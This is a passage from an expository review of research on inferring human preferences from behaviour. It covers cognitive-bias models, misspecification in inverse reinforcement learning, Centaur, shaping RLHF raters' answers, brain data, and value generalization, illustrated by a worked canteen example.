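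*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver with limited attention, who plans using only some of the objects on the road. She chooses them based on how much they improve her plan, minus a penalty for each object she keeps in mind, plus a personal bias such as a habit of ignoring ice. In a simple driving world, the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and recovered their biases about ice and traffic cones fairly well. The bias about parked cars was harder to recover, because hitting one is so damaging that most drivers attend to them whatever their habits. The method also worked on simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes, using about 12 minutes of driving for each set of biases.

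In the same paper, Banerjee and colleagues tried to explain an inattentive driver's behaviour with standard inverse reinforcement learning. Even when the learner could assume that she got a bonus for driving on ice, that she was impatient, or that she acted at random, it reproduced her behaviour badly. A good fit would still have been misleading, since a route planner that assumed she liked ice would send her over more of it. But Banerjee and colleagues assumed they already knew the driver's goals and inferred only her biases, leaving the problem of estimating both at once to future work.

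Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, treat forgetting in a similar way. Their simulated person sees an object in one room, then must walk to the matching end of a T-shaped corridor while her memory of the object decays. She acts sensibly on what she remembers, even when it is wrong. The learner, which knew the task, needed fewer than 100 steps to estimate how fast she forgets, and it tracked what she believed along the way. An assistant could use these estimates to decide whether she needs a small reminder or direct instructions.

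Tests on real people are rarer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applied a model to recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. The model assumes one reward function per task and a planning depth that changes with the situation. On attempts held back for testing, it predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time at the crossing and 72% on the motorway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. A program that imitated people without using a reward function was more accurate than both, at 69% and 79%.

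The better planner hardly changed the estimated rewards. The two methods' reward functions agreed almost as closely as those from repeated runs of one method. Both methods also separated what people wanted from what they did. At the crossing, both reward functions favoured walking forward over standing still in all ten kinds of situation the researchers compared, although people stood still more often in six of them, as would be expected if they wanted to cross but were waiting for a gap.

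Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred planning depth with questionnaire answers, a rare attempt to check a planner's parameters against evidence other than behaviour. More anxious people varied their depth less, but the link was no longer clear once the researchers controlled for task performance. On the motorway, more impulsive people changed their depth more when they came up behind another car. That result was statistically strong, though the measure varied a lot between training runs.

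A parameter can also be hard to estimate even when the planner's form is right. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) studied a relative of hyperbolic discounting. They found that choices usually determine how impatient a person is in principle, but that precise estimates are difficult because the assumptions economists use to separate impatience from preference capture reversals poorly. One remedy is to choose informative situations in advance, as *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) does for the limits on people's planning.

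People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone who is learning by experience, such as a viewer trying out film genres. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best for her. In the simplest setting, it does well enough by predicting that she likes whatever she chose last. But no method is guaranteed to find how much better the best option is than the others. If the observer makes the stronger assumption that she follows the Boltzmann formula, with estimates that gradually approach the truth, it can use the same choices to infer the size of the differences from how often she picks each option.

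### The canteen in numbers

The canteen example shows how much such a claim can contribute. On three days, the woman ordered fruit in the morning and took cake in the evening. Suppose that fruit is worth either one point more to her than cake or one point less, with both equally likely beforehand, and that β = 2. If she has no bias, the Boltzmann formula gives her a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881 of choosing the option she prefers and 0.119 of choosing the other.

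If she prefers fruit, three of her choices match her preference and three do not, so the probability of all six is 0.881³ × 0.119³, or about 0.0012. The probability is the same if she prefers cake, so the odds stay even.

Now suppose the designer adds temptation to the model, which makes cake seem two points better when it is in front of her. If she really prefers fruit by one point, fruit leads by one point in the morning and cake leads by one point in the evening, so each of her six choices has a probability of 0.881. The probability of all six is about 0.47. If she really prefers cake by one point, her three evening choices of cake are almost certain, but her three morning orders of fruit were all mistakes, and the probability of all six choices is about 0.0017. The odds are about 278 to 1 that she prefers fruit.

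A different designer thinks she wants to look healthy when she fills in the form, and that this adds two points to fruit in the morning. Under this assumption the conclusion reverses, and the odds are about 278 to 1 that she prefers cake.

| Model of how she chooses | Probability of the six choices if she prefers fruit | Probability if she prefers cake | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann with no bias | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | Even |
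| Temptation adds 2 to cake in the evening | 0.47 | 0.0017 | 278 to 1 for fruit |
| Wish to look healthy adds 2 to fruit in the morning | 0.0017 | 0.47 | 278 to 1 for cake |

The best explanation under each biased model gives the choices exactly the same probability, because the formula uses only the total pull of each option. In both explanations, fruit leads by one point in the morning and cake by one point in the evening. Her choices don't show how much of each lead is preference and how much is bias, so that split comes entirely from the psychological model.

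More days of the same kind would make this worse. After ten days of fruit orders and evening cake, a learner with the temptation model would put the odds at about 140 million to 1 in favor of her preferring fruit, and a learner with the other model would be equally sure that she prefers cake. Both would predict her behavior very well, so neither would have evidence that its model was wrong.

Averaged over the two possible preferences, the six choices are about 200 times as probable under either biased model as under the unbiased one, so a learner that considered all three models would soon conclude that she has some systematic bias. If it gave the two biased models equal weight at the start, it would rightly return to even odds on whether she prefers fruit or cake.

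### Evidence from outside the six choices

A new situation could distinguish these two models, because they assume the bias occurs in different circumstances. Suppose the canteen lets her order in the morning on a form that no colleague can see. If she prefers fruit but is prone to temptation, she will order fruit with probability 0.881. If she prefers cake but was keeping up appearances, the probability is 0.119. Each private order for fruit therefore favours the temptation model by about 7 to 1, and three such orders favour it by about 400 to 1.

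This works only if the designer assumes that appearances matter only when someone is watching. The person ordering may also like to think of herself as someone who eats fruit, and that wish would add the same two points on a private form. The two explanations would then make the same predictions for every morning and evening, so no number of orders could distinguish them.

Other evidence would have to come from what she thinks about her choices. She might regret the cake the next day, as the smoker who wishes to quit regrets her cigarettes. An interviewer could ask her to reflect on both choices, with all the facts and no food in sight, and say which one she stands by. Or someone could ask what she would advise a friend in the same position, which removes the influence of both the cake in front of her and her own hunger.

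All of these are more behaviour, and the learner needs a model of what causes it. Suppose it assumes that people who gave in to temptation voice regret 60% of the time, and people who really wanted the cake only 20% of the time. Three separate expressions of regret then favour temptation by 27 to 1. But a woman who orders fruit to look healthy may well say she regrets the cake for the same reason. If she would do so 60% of the time, her regret is no evidence that she gave in to temptation. To estimate these percentages from other people, the learner would first have to know which of them had really wanted their cake.

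Reflection and advice raise a similar difficulty. Someone who has just eaten and is thinking calmly is in much the same state as she was in the morning, so she may well side with the morning order. Trusting her judgment would again mean deciding that calm choices count for more. Her advice to a friend may be based on what she thinks people ought to recommend, or on a concern for the friend's health that she doesn't feel about her own. Many people would still accept regret and reflection as good evidence, and they may be right, but doing so requires normative assumptions.

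Some biases are easier to identify as errors because there is an independent standard to judge them by. If a person with a false belief changes her choice after learning the facts, few would insist that her first choice showed what she wanted. Someone who thinks a conjunction of two claims is more probable than one of them alone has made a mistake in logic. Loss aversion is less clear, since a person may understand a gamble perfectly and still mind losing more than she enjoys winning.

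*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* shows how well a correction can work when such a standard exists. For each comparison, a language model estimates how likely the chosen answer is to reflect a cognitive bias, and the training procedure lowers β for the choices that seem biased so that they count for less. The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated judges who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The chatbot trained with the adjusted β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model before this training and about 2% for versions trained with a fixed β. Almost all of the improvement was on biases that the language model could recognise clearly better than by chance.

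The paper assumes that people have true preferences behind the ones they express, and it acknowledges that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism. It defends the approach on the grounds that it reinterprets feedback only where long-running experiments have found people to be less rational. In the canteen example, the language model would still have to decide which of the woman's choices to discount. Under the plain Boltzmann calculation, discounting the three evenings completely would give odds of about 400 to 1 that she prefers fruit, while discounting the three mornings instead would give the same odds for cake.

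## What happens when the psychological model is wrong

In the canteen example, one designer assumed temptation and another assumed a wish to look healthy, and they drew opposite conclusions from the same six choices. At least one of them had the wrong model. Misspecification is a mismatch between how the learner assumes a person decides and how the person really decides. Nobody has a complete model of human decisions, so every learner has this problem to some degree. A designer needs to know which errors matter and how much.

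### Why more data does not help

Suppose an assistant watches only the woman's evening choices and assumes she has no bias. Fruit is really worth one point more to her than cake, but temptation adds two points to cake at the counter. With β = 2, she takes the cake on about 88% of evenings. The assistant's model can produce that percentage only if cake is worth one point more to her than fruit. Watching ten thousand evenings instead of ten makes the estimate of the percentage much more precise, but it doesn't remove the two-point error in the estimated value of cake relative to fruit.

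Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this into a general form. In the notation used earlier, a learner with unlimited data ends up with a reward function R̂ such that

p̂(R̂) = p(R),

where p is the person's real planner, R is her real reward function and p̂ is the planner that the learner assumes. If p̂ and p differ, R̂ may differ from R, and watching for longer cannot help because the equation already assumes unlimited data. The learner may not get any warning either. In the evening example its model fits her choices perfectly.

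### Errors that do little harm

Some wrong models still produce usable reward functions. Skalse and Abate apply two tests. The weaker test is whether the same policy is best under both the inferred reward function and the real one. The stronger test is whether both put all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy is unavailable.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality passes the weaker test as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. Suppose someone picks her favourite dish 60% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Her errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula, because she is as likely to make a terrible choice as a mediocre one, but the learner will still identify her favourite. It will also conclude that she likes all the other dishes equally, so it could choose a terrible one for her when the favourite sells out.

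The learner can pass the stronger test only if it is wrong about nothing except β. If it assumes β = 1 when β is really 2, it doubles every difference in value but leaves the order unchanged. It would still overestimate how strongly she feels, which could matter if the assistant had to weigh her wishes against a colleague's.

Other common models are less robust to error. Skalse and Abate find that if the learner assumes people always choose the best option, no error in that assumption is safe, even by the weaker test.

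The woman in the canteen does not meet the condition for the weaker test, because in the evening she most often chooses the option she values less. The Boltzmann assumption works despite many kinds of random error, but it fails when someone makes the same mistake most of the time.

### A slightly wrong discount rate

A learner also has to assume how much people care about the future. It usually does this with a discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of waiting. At a rate of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value. Researchers' estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

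Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that a learner with the wrong discount rate has no guarantee of even finding the best policy, but they presumed that a nearly correct rate would lead to a nearly correct reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a nearly correct rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function.

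The distance between two reward functions can be measured on a scale from 0, when they put all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Unrelated reward functions score about 0.5. If the assumed discount rate differs even slightly from the real one, the learned reward function is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true reward function, so the two could have almost nothing to do with each other. This theorem covers all the standard models, including Boltzmann rationality, and any environment in which actions make a difference.

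Their explanation uses a person who can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. To put numbers on it, suppose a man can walk straight home, which is worth 0 points to him, or go to the gym first. The workout costs him 89.5 points, and one step later he feels 100 points better. His real discount rate is 0.90, so the gym is worth

−89.5 + 0.90 × 100 = 0.5,

and he goes slightly more often than not.

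The learner assumes a discount rate of 0.91. Suppose it already has the correct value for the good feeling, 100 points. A gym visit must be worth 0.5 points in total to explain how often he goes, so the learner infers that the workout itself is worth −90.5 points. An assistant that plans for him with these values and his real discount rate then calculates −90.5 + 90 = −0.5, so the error of 0.01 in the learner's assumed rate changes the recommendation from going to the gym to skipping it.

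The error can be much larger if the learner has to infer both numbers. Call the good feeling G. Every value of G fits the man's behaviour equally well as long as the cost of the workout changes to match, and at his real discount rate the gym then seems to be worth

0.5 − 0.01 × G.

The recommendation is still right when G = 10, but when G = 10,000 the gym looks like a terrible choice. If the assistant also planned with 0.91, the errors would cancel on this route, but they might not if the good feeling came earlier or later.

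The theorem describes the worst case. A learner whose prior favored moderate numbers would rarely infer a benefit of 10,000 points and a penalty almost as large. Skalse and Abate accept that one bad case is enough for a model to fail their definition, and that prior knowledge about the reward function could rule such cases out. The designer would then have to be sure that this knowledge had not also ruled out the real reward function.

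They prove a similar result for learners that are wrong about how the world responds to actions. In one of their examples, a person on a grid tries to step right. On slippery ground, she is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. She might value each of these at 1 point, or she might value the straight step at −1 and each diagonal at 2, which also averages 1. She would behave the same way on slippery ground in both cases. On dry ground, where she always goes straight, she would want to step right in the first case and avoid it in the second. A learner that thinks the ground was dry when it was slippery can therefore get her preferences backwards.

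Small errors in predicted behaviour can also lead an AI to infer the wrong preferences. Someone who scores fruit at 10.001 and cake at 10 behaves almost exactly like someone with the opposite scores. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward has this weakness. The mistake hardly matters if the person barely cares which she gets, but it could do serious harm if she has strong preferences and chooses almost at random because she is very careless.

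They call their results a serious challenge to inferring preferences from behaviour. They recommend checking inferred reward functions carefully and combining behaviour with other data.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about whether improving the model of the person reliably improves the inferred reward. If it does, psychologists' work on human biases is useful even though it will never be finished.

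They start with an invented bad case. Someone can set a slider anywhere from 0 to 1, and an unknown number θ describes her taste. If θ is near 0 she likes low settings, and if it is near 1 she likes high ones. The learner sees her choose exactly 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But she might really like low settings and have an unusual attraction to a tiny region around 1, which makes her a billion times as likely to choose it as the model predicts. If the region is narrow enough, the model describes almost all her behaviour accurately, but the inferred taste is the opposite of the real one.

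Hong and colleagues prove that such a person can exist for any set of observations, provided the actions vary continuously. They think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's bias would have to fall exactly where the learner happened to observe them.

They then look for a condition that excludes it. As the learner tries different values of θ, the logarithm of the probability of each action must form a single hump that curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises cannot become more attractive again later. If the real person and the assumed model both satisfy this, and only one value of θ fits best, then

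average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here D measures how much the model's predictions differ from what the person does, averaged over the situations she gets into. It is zero if the model's probabilities match hers exactly. A better model has a smaller D, which gives a tighter limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues found a simple case where this natural-sounding condition fails. On a small grid, going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, and a bad one in between. A learner that sees someone go up must then choose between two separate ranges of θ.

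The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive an upper limit on D for cases where the person's discount rate differs from the assumed one. One of their test environments has five actions and rewards of up to three points. For discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula guarantees only that D is below 500. For comparison, mistaking someone who takes cake 88% of the time for someone who takes fruit 88% of the time gives a D of about 1.5.

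Much of the argument therefore relies on experiments. In the simplest ones, a simulated person crossed a grid to reach a goal worth three points, with traps on the way and a safer stopping place worth one point. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about the future. The learner assumed they had neither bias and tried to infer how much the goal was worth. Across three grids, small differences between the learner's model and the person produced small errors in the inferred reward.

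The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from the player's steering. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people, then gave the learner models ranging from a near-perfect player to the imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation.

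This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The learner had to find a single number, the researchers knew the right answer, and each improved model included more of the behaviour it had to explain. A psychologist who corrects for one bias but not another has no such guarantee of getting closer to the right answer.

Skalse and Abate object that more than one reward function usually fits the data, and that Hong and colleagues leave it unclear how often their condition holds. They also object to measuring error by how far the inferred numbers are from the true ones. In the canteen example, suppose temptation adds only 0.1 points to cake. A learner that watches the evenings and ignores temptation will underestimate the woman's preference for fruit by 0.1 points, however strong that preference is. The assistant will still order fruit if she prefers it by a full point, but will order cake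 if she prefers fruit by only 0.05 points. Hong and colleagues would count these as equally small errors, while Skalse and Abate would count the first as harmless and the second as the worst possible.

The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to. A small error in the model can reverse a close preference, but in a choice between two meals this does the woman very little harm. The danger is greater when an assistant plans many steps ahead, because large benefits and drawbacks can then nearly cancel, as they did for the man at the gym.

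### Learning the biases from data

If hand-written models of human biases are always wrong, the learner could try to work out the biases itself. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this approach. In one example, a student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but she underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that accounts only for impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing at night. Its assistant could then delete the draft so that she could write it again.

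Armstrong and Mindermann's proof rules out learning the planner with no assumptions at all, so Shah and colleagues looked for the weakest assumptions that might be enough. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They admit that this is a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different areas of life. It also leaves the mirror-image explanation open, in which the person wants the opposite of what she seems to want. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

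- The person is close to optimal, so the learner should prefer planners that mostly succeed.
- The learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, and can study her mistakes there.

The planner is a neural network that takes a description of a task and a reward function and returns a policy. Under the second assumption, the researchers first train it on the tasks with known rewards until it reproduces the person's behaviour, mistakes included. Then they hold the network fixed and search for the reward functions that make it reproduce her behaviour in the other tasks. Under the first assumption, they have no known rewards, so they push the learned planner towards optimal planning instead.

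The demonstrators were simulated people moving around a grid. Some gave in to nearby rewards, some planned detours to avoid temptation, some underestimated or overestimated the risk of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead.

Learning the planner sometimes led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. A slightly wrong model with exact planning did better overall, even when the learner knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners need a compromise between flexible methods and what psychologists already know about biases. They also expected their method to improve as neural networks became better at planning, so their 2019 result is weak evidence about what is possible now.

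Better networks would not remove the need for the assumptions. To learn the canteen woman's planner, researchers would need situations in which they already knew her preferences. For example, they could pay her to pick the healthier of two meals and see how often cake distracts her. But she may not resist cake for money in the same way that she resists it for her own reasons.

### Centaur, a learned model of human choices

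Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made a much larger attempt to learn how people choose. In *Centaur*, they presented what they call a foundation model of human cognition, and they published a revised account in 2025. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes how they fine-tuned an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on a collection of psychology experiments called Psych-101. They used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

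Psych-101, the dataset used to train and test Centaur, covers more than 10 million trials by about 60,000 participants in 160 tasks, according to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment on the model. After training, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than every leading model built for a particular task. Its successful predictions include decisions in the part of Psych-101 set aside for testing. This range is impressive because most of the models described so far cover a single task or bias.

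Researchers disagree about what this success means. Binz and colleagues originally called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but toned the claim down in the published version. They still treated accurate prediction across many tasks as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, partly because Centaur's internal representations seemed to become more human-like during training. *Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* raises theoretical concerns about inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like behaviour.

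The distinction between predicting choices and identifying preferences matters for value learning even if Binz and colleagues are right. Centaur takes a description of a situation and returns the probability of each response, so it approximates a policy. It doesn't divide that policy into a planner and a reward function, and even a perfect approximation would be compatible with any preference. A version of Centaur trained on canteen meals might correctly predict that the woman will order fruit and take cake, but an assistant couldn't infer from that prediction which to order for her.

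Predictive accuracy is therefore the wrong standard for choosing between models here. Skalse and Abate similarly point out that when inverse reinforcement learning is used to imitate someone, a false account of what she wants is harmless as long as it produces the right behaviour, but the account has to be right if the goal is to find out what she wants.

A model like Centaur could still help indirectly. In many psychology experiments, the researchers set the goal, for example by paying participants for each point they score. The data then show how people err when their goal is known, which is close to the known rewards that Shah and colleagues wanted. A learner could use such a model to estimate how often people with a given goal make a given mistake. This would work only if participants wanted what the researchers paid them for, and not just to finish quickly, and if their errors in the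 laboratory resembled their errors in everyday life.

### Changing the person's answers to fit the model

Researchers can try to get people to behave more like the model instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A vehicle loses one point per move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short clips.

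Most methods of learning from comparisons assume that people judge a clip by its total score. People may instead judge it by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. Suppose the destination is ten moves away. In clip A, the vehicle makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination, for a total of −3. Clip A scores one point higher but leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination, so its decisions are five points worse overall.

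A person who judges decisions will choose B, the clip without the coin, about 99% of the time. Both clips contain three moves, so a learner that assumes she judges total scores can fit her choices only by giving a coin a value of minus five points. The learner gets the value of coins badly wrong even though the person made no mistake and the data are clean.

The researchers tried several ways of steering people towards one standard or the other. They showed the relevant number beside each clip, taught people to calculate it, or changed the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes when they wanted people to judge scores, and which reflected better decision-making when they wanted people to judge decisions.

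| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards total score | Shift towards quality of decisions | Did the learned reward function improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the number beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear | Yes, for both |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Clear | Clear | Only for quality of decisions |
| Taught it in one game and tested in another | 10 | Clear | None | Yes, for both |
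| Changed the question | 9 | Small | Small, possibly chance | Yes, for both |

Showing the number requires the designer to already know the reward function, so it mainly demonstrates that people can be influenced. The other methods could work in practice, though the groups were small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game exhausted people. Participants already tended to judge decisions without training, which also left less room for improvement.

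The effects were not always the intended ones. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would judge how things turned out, including where the vehicle ended up. Instead, people shifted significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions. Answers that fit the assumed model better also did not always lead to a better reward function. People trained to judge by total score did so more consistently, but in the game where they had been trained, their answers led to a worse reward function than the untrained group's.

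The choice between the two standards makes almost no difference for chatbots that give a single reply. It matters more for systems that work through many steps, where a good decision can have a bad result.

The influence could change what people want, or hide it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express the reward function, not the function itself. This is plausible in the game, because the participants had learned the scoring rules and the researchers could check the answers against them, but nobody can check answers about a person's own preferences this way. If people partly work out what they prefer while they answer, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests, there may be no clear line between changing the expression and changing the preference.

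In the canteen example, the woman's answer can depend on the question. She might well point to the cake if asked which plate would give her more pleasure right now, and to the fruit if asked which would be the better decision. A designer who settles on one of these questions will get consistent answers and a model that fits them, but will also have chosen between her morning and evening selves. That choice is a normative assumption, which has moved from the algorithm into the questionnaire, where it is harder to notice.

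The researchers can reply that no question is neutral. They cite studies in which people changed their judgements when they believed their answers would train an AI, sometimes overriding their own views to teach it what they thought it should learn. They see RLHF ratings as more like survey answers than observations of fixed preferences. If every way of asking influences the answers, it may be better to choose the influence deliberately and tell the learner what it was.

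They also suggest collecting several sets of answers, each with its own question and model. A question about results would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while a question about decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. To help the woman in the canteen, the assistant could ask her both questions and record which one each answer belongs to. It would then know that she expects more pleasure from the cake but thinks the fruit is the better decision, without treating either answer as her whole preference.

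## How brain data and psychological models compare and combine

Even after the assistant has asked the woman in the canteen both questions, its designers have to decide what it should order for her on Thursday. They could spend their budget on recording her brain or on a better model of how people like her make decisions.

| | Brain recordings | Psychological models |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the person | Part of her inner mechanism, without labels | No new view of her mechanism, but labels such as "belief" and "temptation" |
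| Source of the labels | Choices, ratings or a rule for good performance | Theories, and experiments in which researchers set the goal |
| Separating error from preference | Only as well as the training labels do | Through explicit assumptions about biases |
| Reach into new situations | New things that resemble old ones and that she can see or imagine | Anything the model can connect to values she is known to have |
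| Cost | Equipment and sessions for each person | Years of research, then little for each person |
| How it can mislead | A craving or a visual impression can pass for a preference | The wrong bias can produce a confident wrong answer |
| Privacy | The record may contain more than she agreed to reveal | Ordinary choices may expose her weaknesses |

### Using each source to check the other

Armstrong's three levels of access help explain the first row. A recording gives partial white-box access, because it shows activity in some areas of her brain at some moments, but it doesn't label any area "preference". A psychological model provides the labels that structured white-box access requires, but it attaches them to a diagram that psychologists drew, and her brain may have no separate part that corresponds to "temptation".

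This makes the two sources useful together. In the canteen example, the temptation model and the model that includes a wish to look healthy fitted the woman's orders equally well, so more orders of the same kind could not separate them, but a brain recording might. Suppose neuroscientists have a decoder that detects the effort of resisting food on 70% of evenings when people give in to temptation, and on 30% of evenings when they simply want the cake. If it detects effort on all three evenings recorded, the odds of temptation rise about 13-fold.

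Researchers use psychological models to decide what to look for in a brain recording, and the recording adds evidence that a dieter's food orders don't contain. But the neuroscientists had to train the decoder on someone, perhaps dieters who said they wanted to resist cake. Taking those dieters at their word is a normative assumption.

Many brain decoders work poorly on people they were not trained on, so each new user may need her own recording sessions. A psychological model of temptation takes a lot of work to develop, but an assistant can then apply it to a new user just by watching what she chooses. Researchers can check a decoder's accuracy on new recordings and a psychological model's predictions on new choices. Neither test shows whether the method has mistaken a lapse for a preference, which is the most important error to catch here.

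Brain data and psychological models both raise privacy problems. The woman can decide what to tell an interviewer, but she can't hold back an involuntary brain response. Donoso counts it as an advantage that later discoveries could reveal new signals in old scans, but this also means she can't know what she is agreeing to reveal. She may never notice a psychological model, because it needs no headset. A canteen that has estimated how easily she gives in to temptation could use the estimate to help her, or to put the cake where she is most likely to take it.

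### Preferences about things nobody has met

The value generalization problem is de Font-Reaulx's name for predicting values that a person never gets to show in her behaviour. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had the chance to run away from one. A learner would face this problem even if it had interpreted every past choice correctly. The problem also grows with the learner's power. A music app only needs to predict which songs people like, while a system that could change a whole society would need to predict how people feel about things that have never happened.

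Statistics can predict some of a person's preferences about things she hasn't encountered. Spotify can predict whether someone will like a band she has never heard, because many other people have heard it. De Font-Reaulx expects this approach to fail when a preference depends on someone's personal circumstances or when an outcome has no precedent. Brain decoders have a similar limit. A decoder trained on responses to snacks can probably score a new snack, but there is little reason to trust its score for a new tax.

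People manage such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens other things the cousin surely values, such as his health. Many values derive from others in this way, so a learner that knows some of them can work out more. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

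V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum covers the further outcomes x that o affects. After some rearranging, the impact on each of these is

Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x if o) − P(x if not o)).

The first bracket is how much she cares about x, and the second is how much difference she thinks o makes to its probability.

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. To add some numbers, suppose that avoiding flu is worth 50 points to her, and that she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 8%. The impact is 50 × 0.12 = 6 points. If the injection itself is worth −2 points to her, being vaccinated is worth 4 points. If she were already immune, being vaccinated would be worth −2 points.

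Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer from Miriam's visit to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. That inference gives no basis for predicting that she would also want a pill that prevents flu. A learner that models why she wanted the vaccine can predict this without observing her choose a pill.

### How well the proposal works

Suppose the canteen introduces a granola bar that the woman has never seen. The assistant estimates that she would get 1 point of pleasure from the bar and 3 from the cake. Good health is worth 100 points to her, and she believes that eating the bar instead of the cake would raise her chance of it by three percentage points, which adds 3 points to the bar's value. The bar is worth 4 points to her in total and the cake 3, so the assistant orders the bar.

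If the bar actually contains as much sugar as the cake, it does nothing for her health, and the formula gives it only 1 point instead of the 4 it gets based on her beliefs. A designer has to choose whether to use her beliefs or accurate ones. De Font-Reaulx leaves this question open. His own example is a person who smokes only because he falsely thinks it has almost no effect on his health.

The proposal works best when the learner starts from a basic value and derives a more specific one. Inferring a basic value from a specific one is harder. De Font-Reaulx thinks an observer who sees Miriam get a flu shot can infer that she wants to avoid flu, but she may be protecting her grandmother, or her employer may require the shot. Similarly, the woman in the canteen could be ordering fruit because she cares about her health or because she cares what colleagues think. The formula can extend what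 a learner already knows about her values, but it can't identify the basic value to start from.

The reasons behind a choice matter more as situations become less familiar. Three people who never eat meat, one for the sake of animals, one for her health and one because it disgusts her, could have identical past meals. If a shop starts selling meat grown from cells without killing an animal, the first may well buy it and the third will not. A learner that has the wrong reason for a person's diet will make mistakes about every new product for which that reason matters.

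Adding up impacts also causes problems. Suppose avoiding flu matters to Miriam partly because she has a concert ticket. Adding the value of avoiding flu to the value of going to the concert counts the concert twice. A sum also misses cases where having one good thing makes another pointless, as when someone who has an umbrella gets a second one. Some commitments don't trade off at all. A person whose religion forbids pork usually won't eat it, however much they are paid. A designer could give pork a value of minus a million points, but then a one in ten thousand chance of a trace of pork would subtract 100 points, enough to cancel the value of good health in the granola example.

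De Font-Reaulx cites research on the brain's common scale of value as overwhelming support for his view. Hayden and Niv dispute that research, but his proposal doesn't depend on it. People could judge a scorpion by its consequences even if no single set of neurons scores everything. The larger gap is that he hasn't tested his argument with an experiment. A good test would be to ask people about their basic values and beliefs, predict their attitudes to outcomes they have never considered, and compare the predictions with those of a purely statistical method.

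### Emotions shared with other mammals

A learner that needs a starting point could get one from brain research. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) suggests that the learner begin with the emotional systems people share with other mammals, then refine this rough picture by observing people. In Bayesian terms, neuropsychology would supply the prior, P(R).

They divide human values into three components:

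- mammalian values
- human cognition
- several thousand years of social and cultural history

For the first, they use seven systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Panksepp and Biven connect each system to parts of the brain, though play is the hardest to locate. Seeking, which drives exploration and the search for food, involves regions that use dopamine. Care, which makes animals look after their young, involves the hormone oxytocin.

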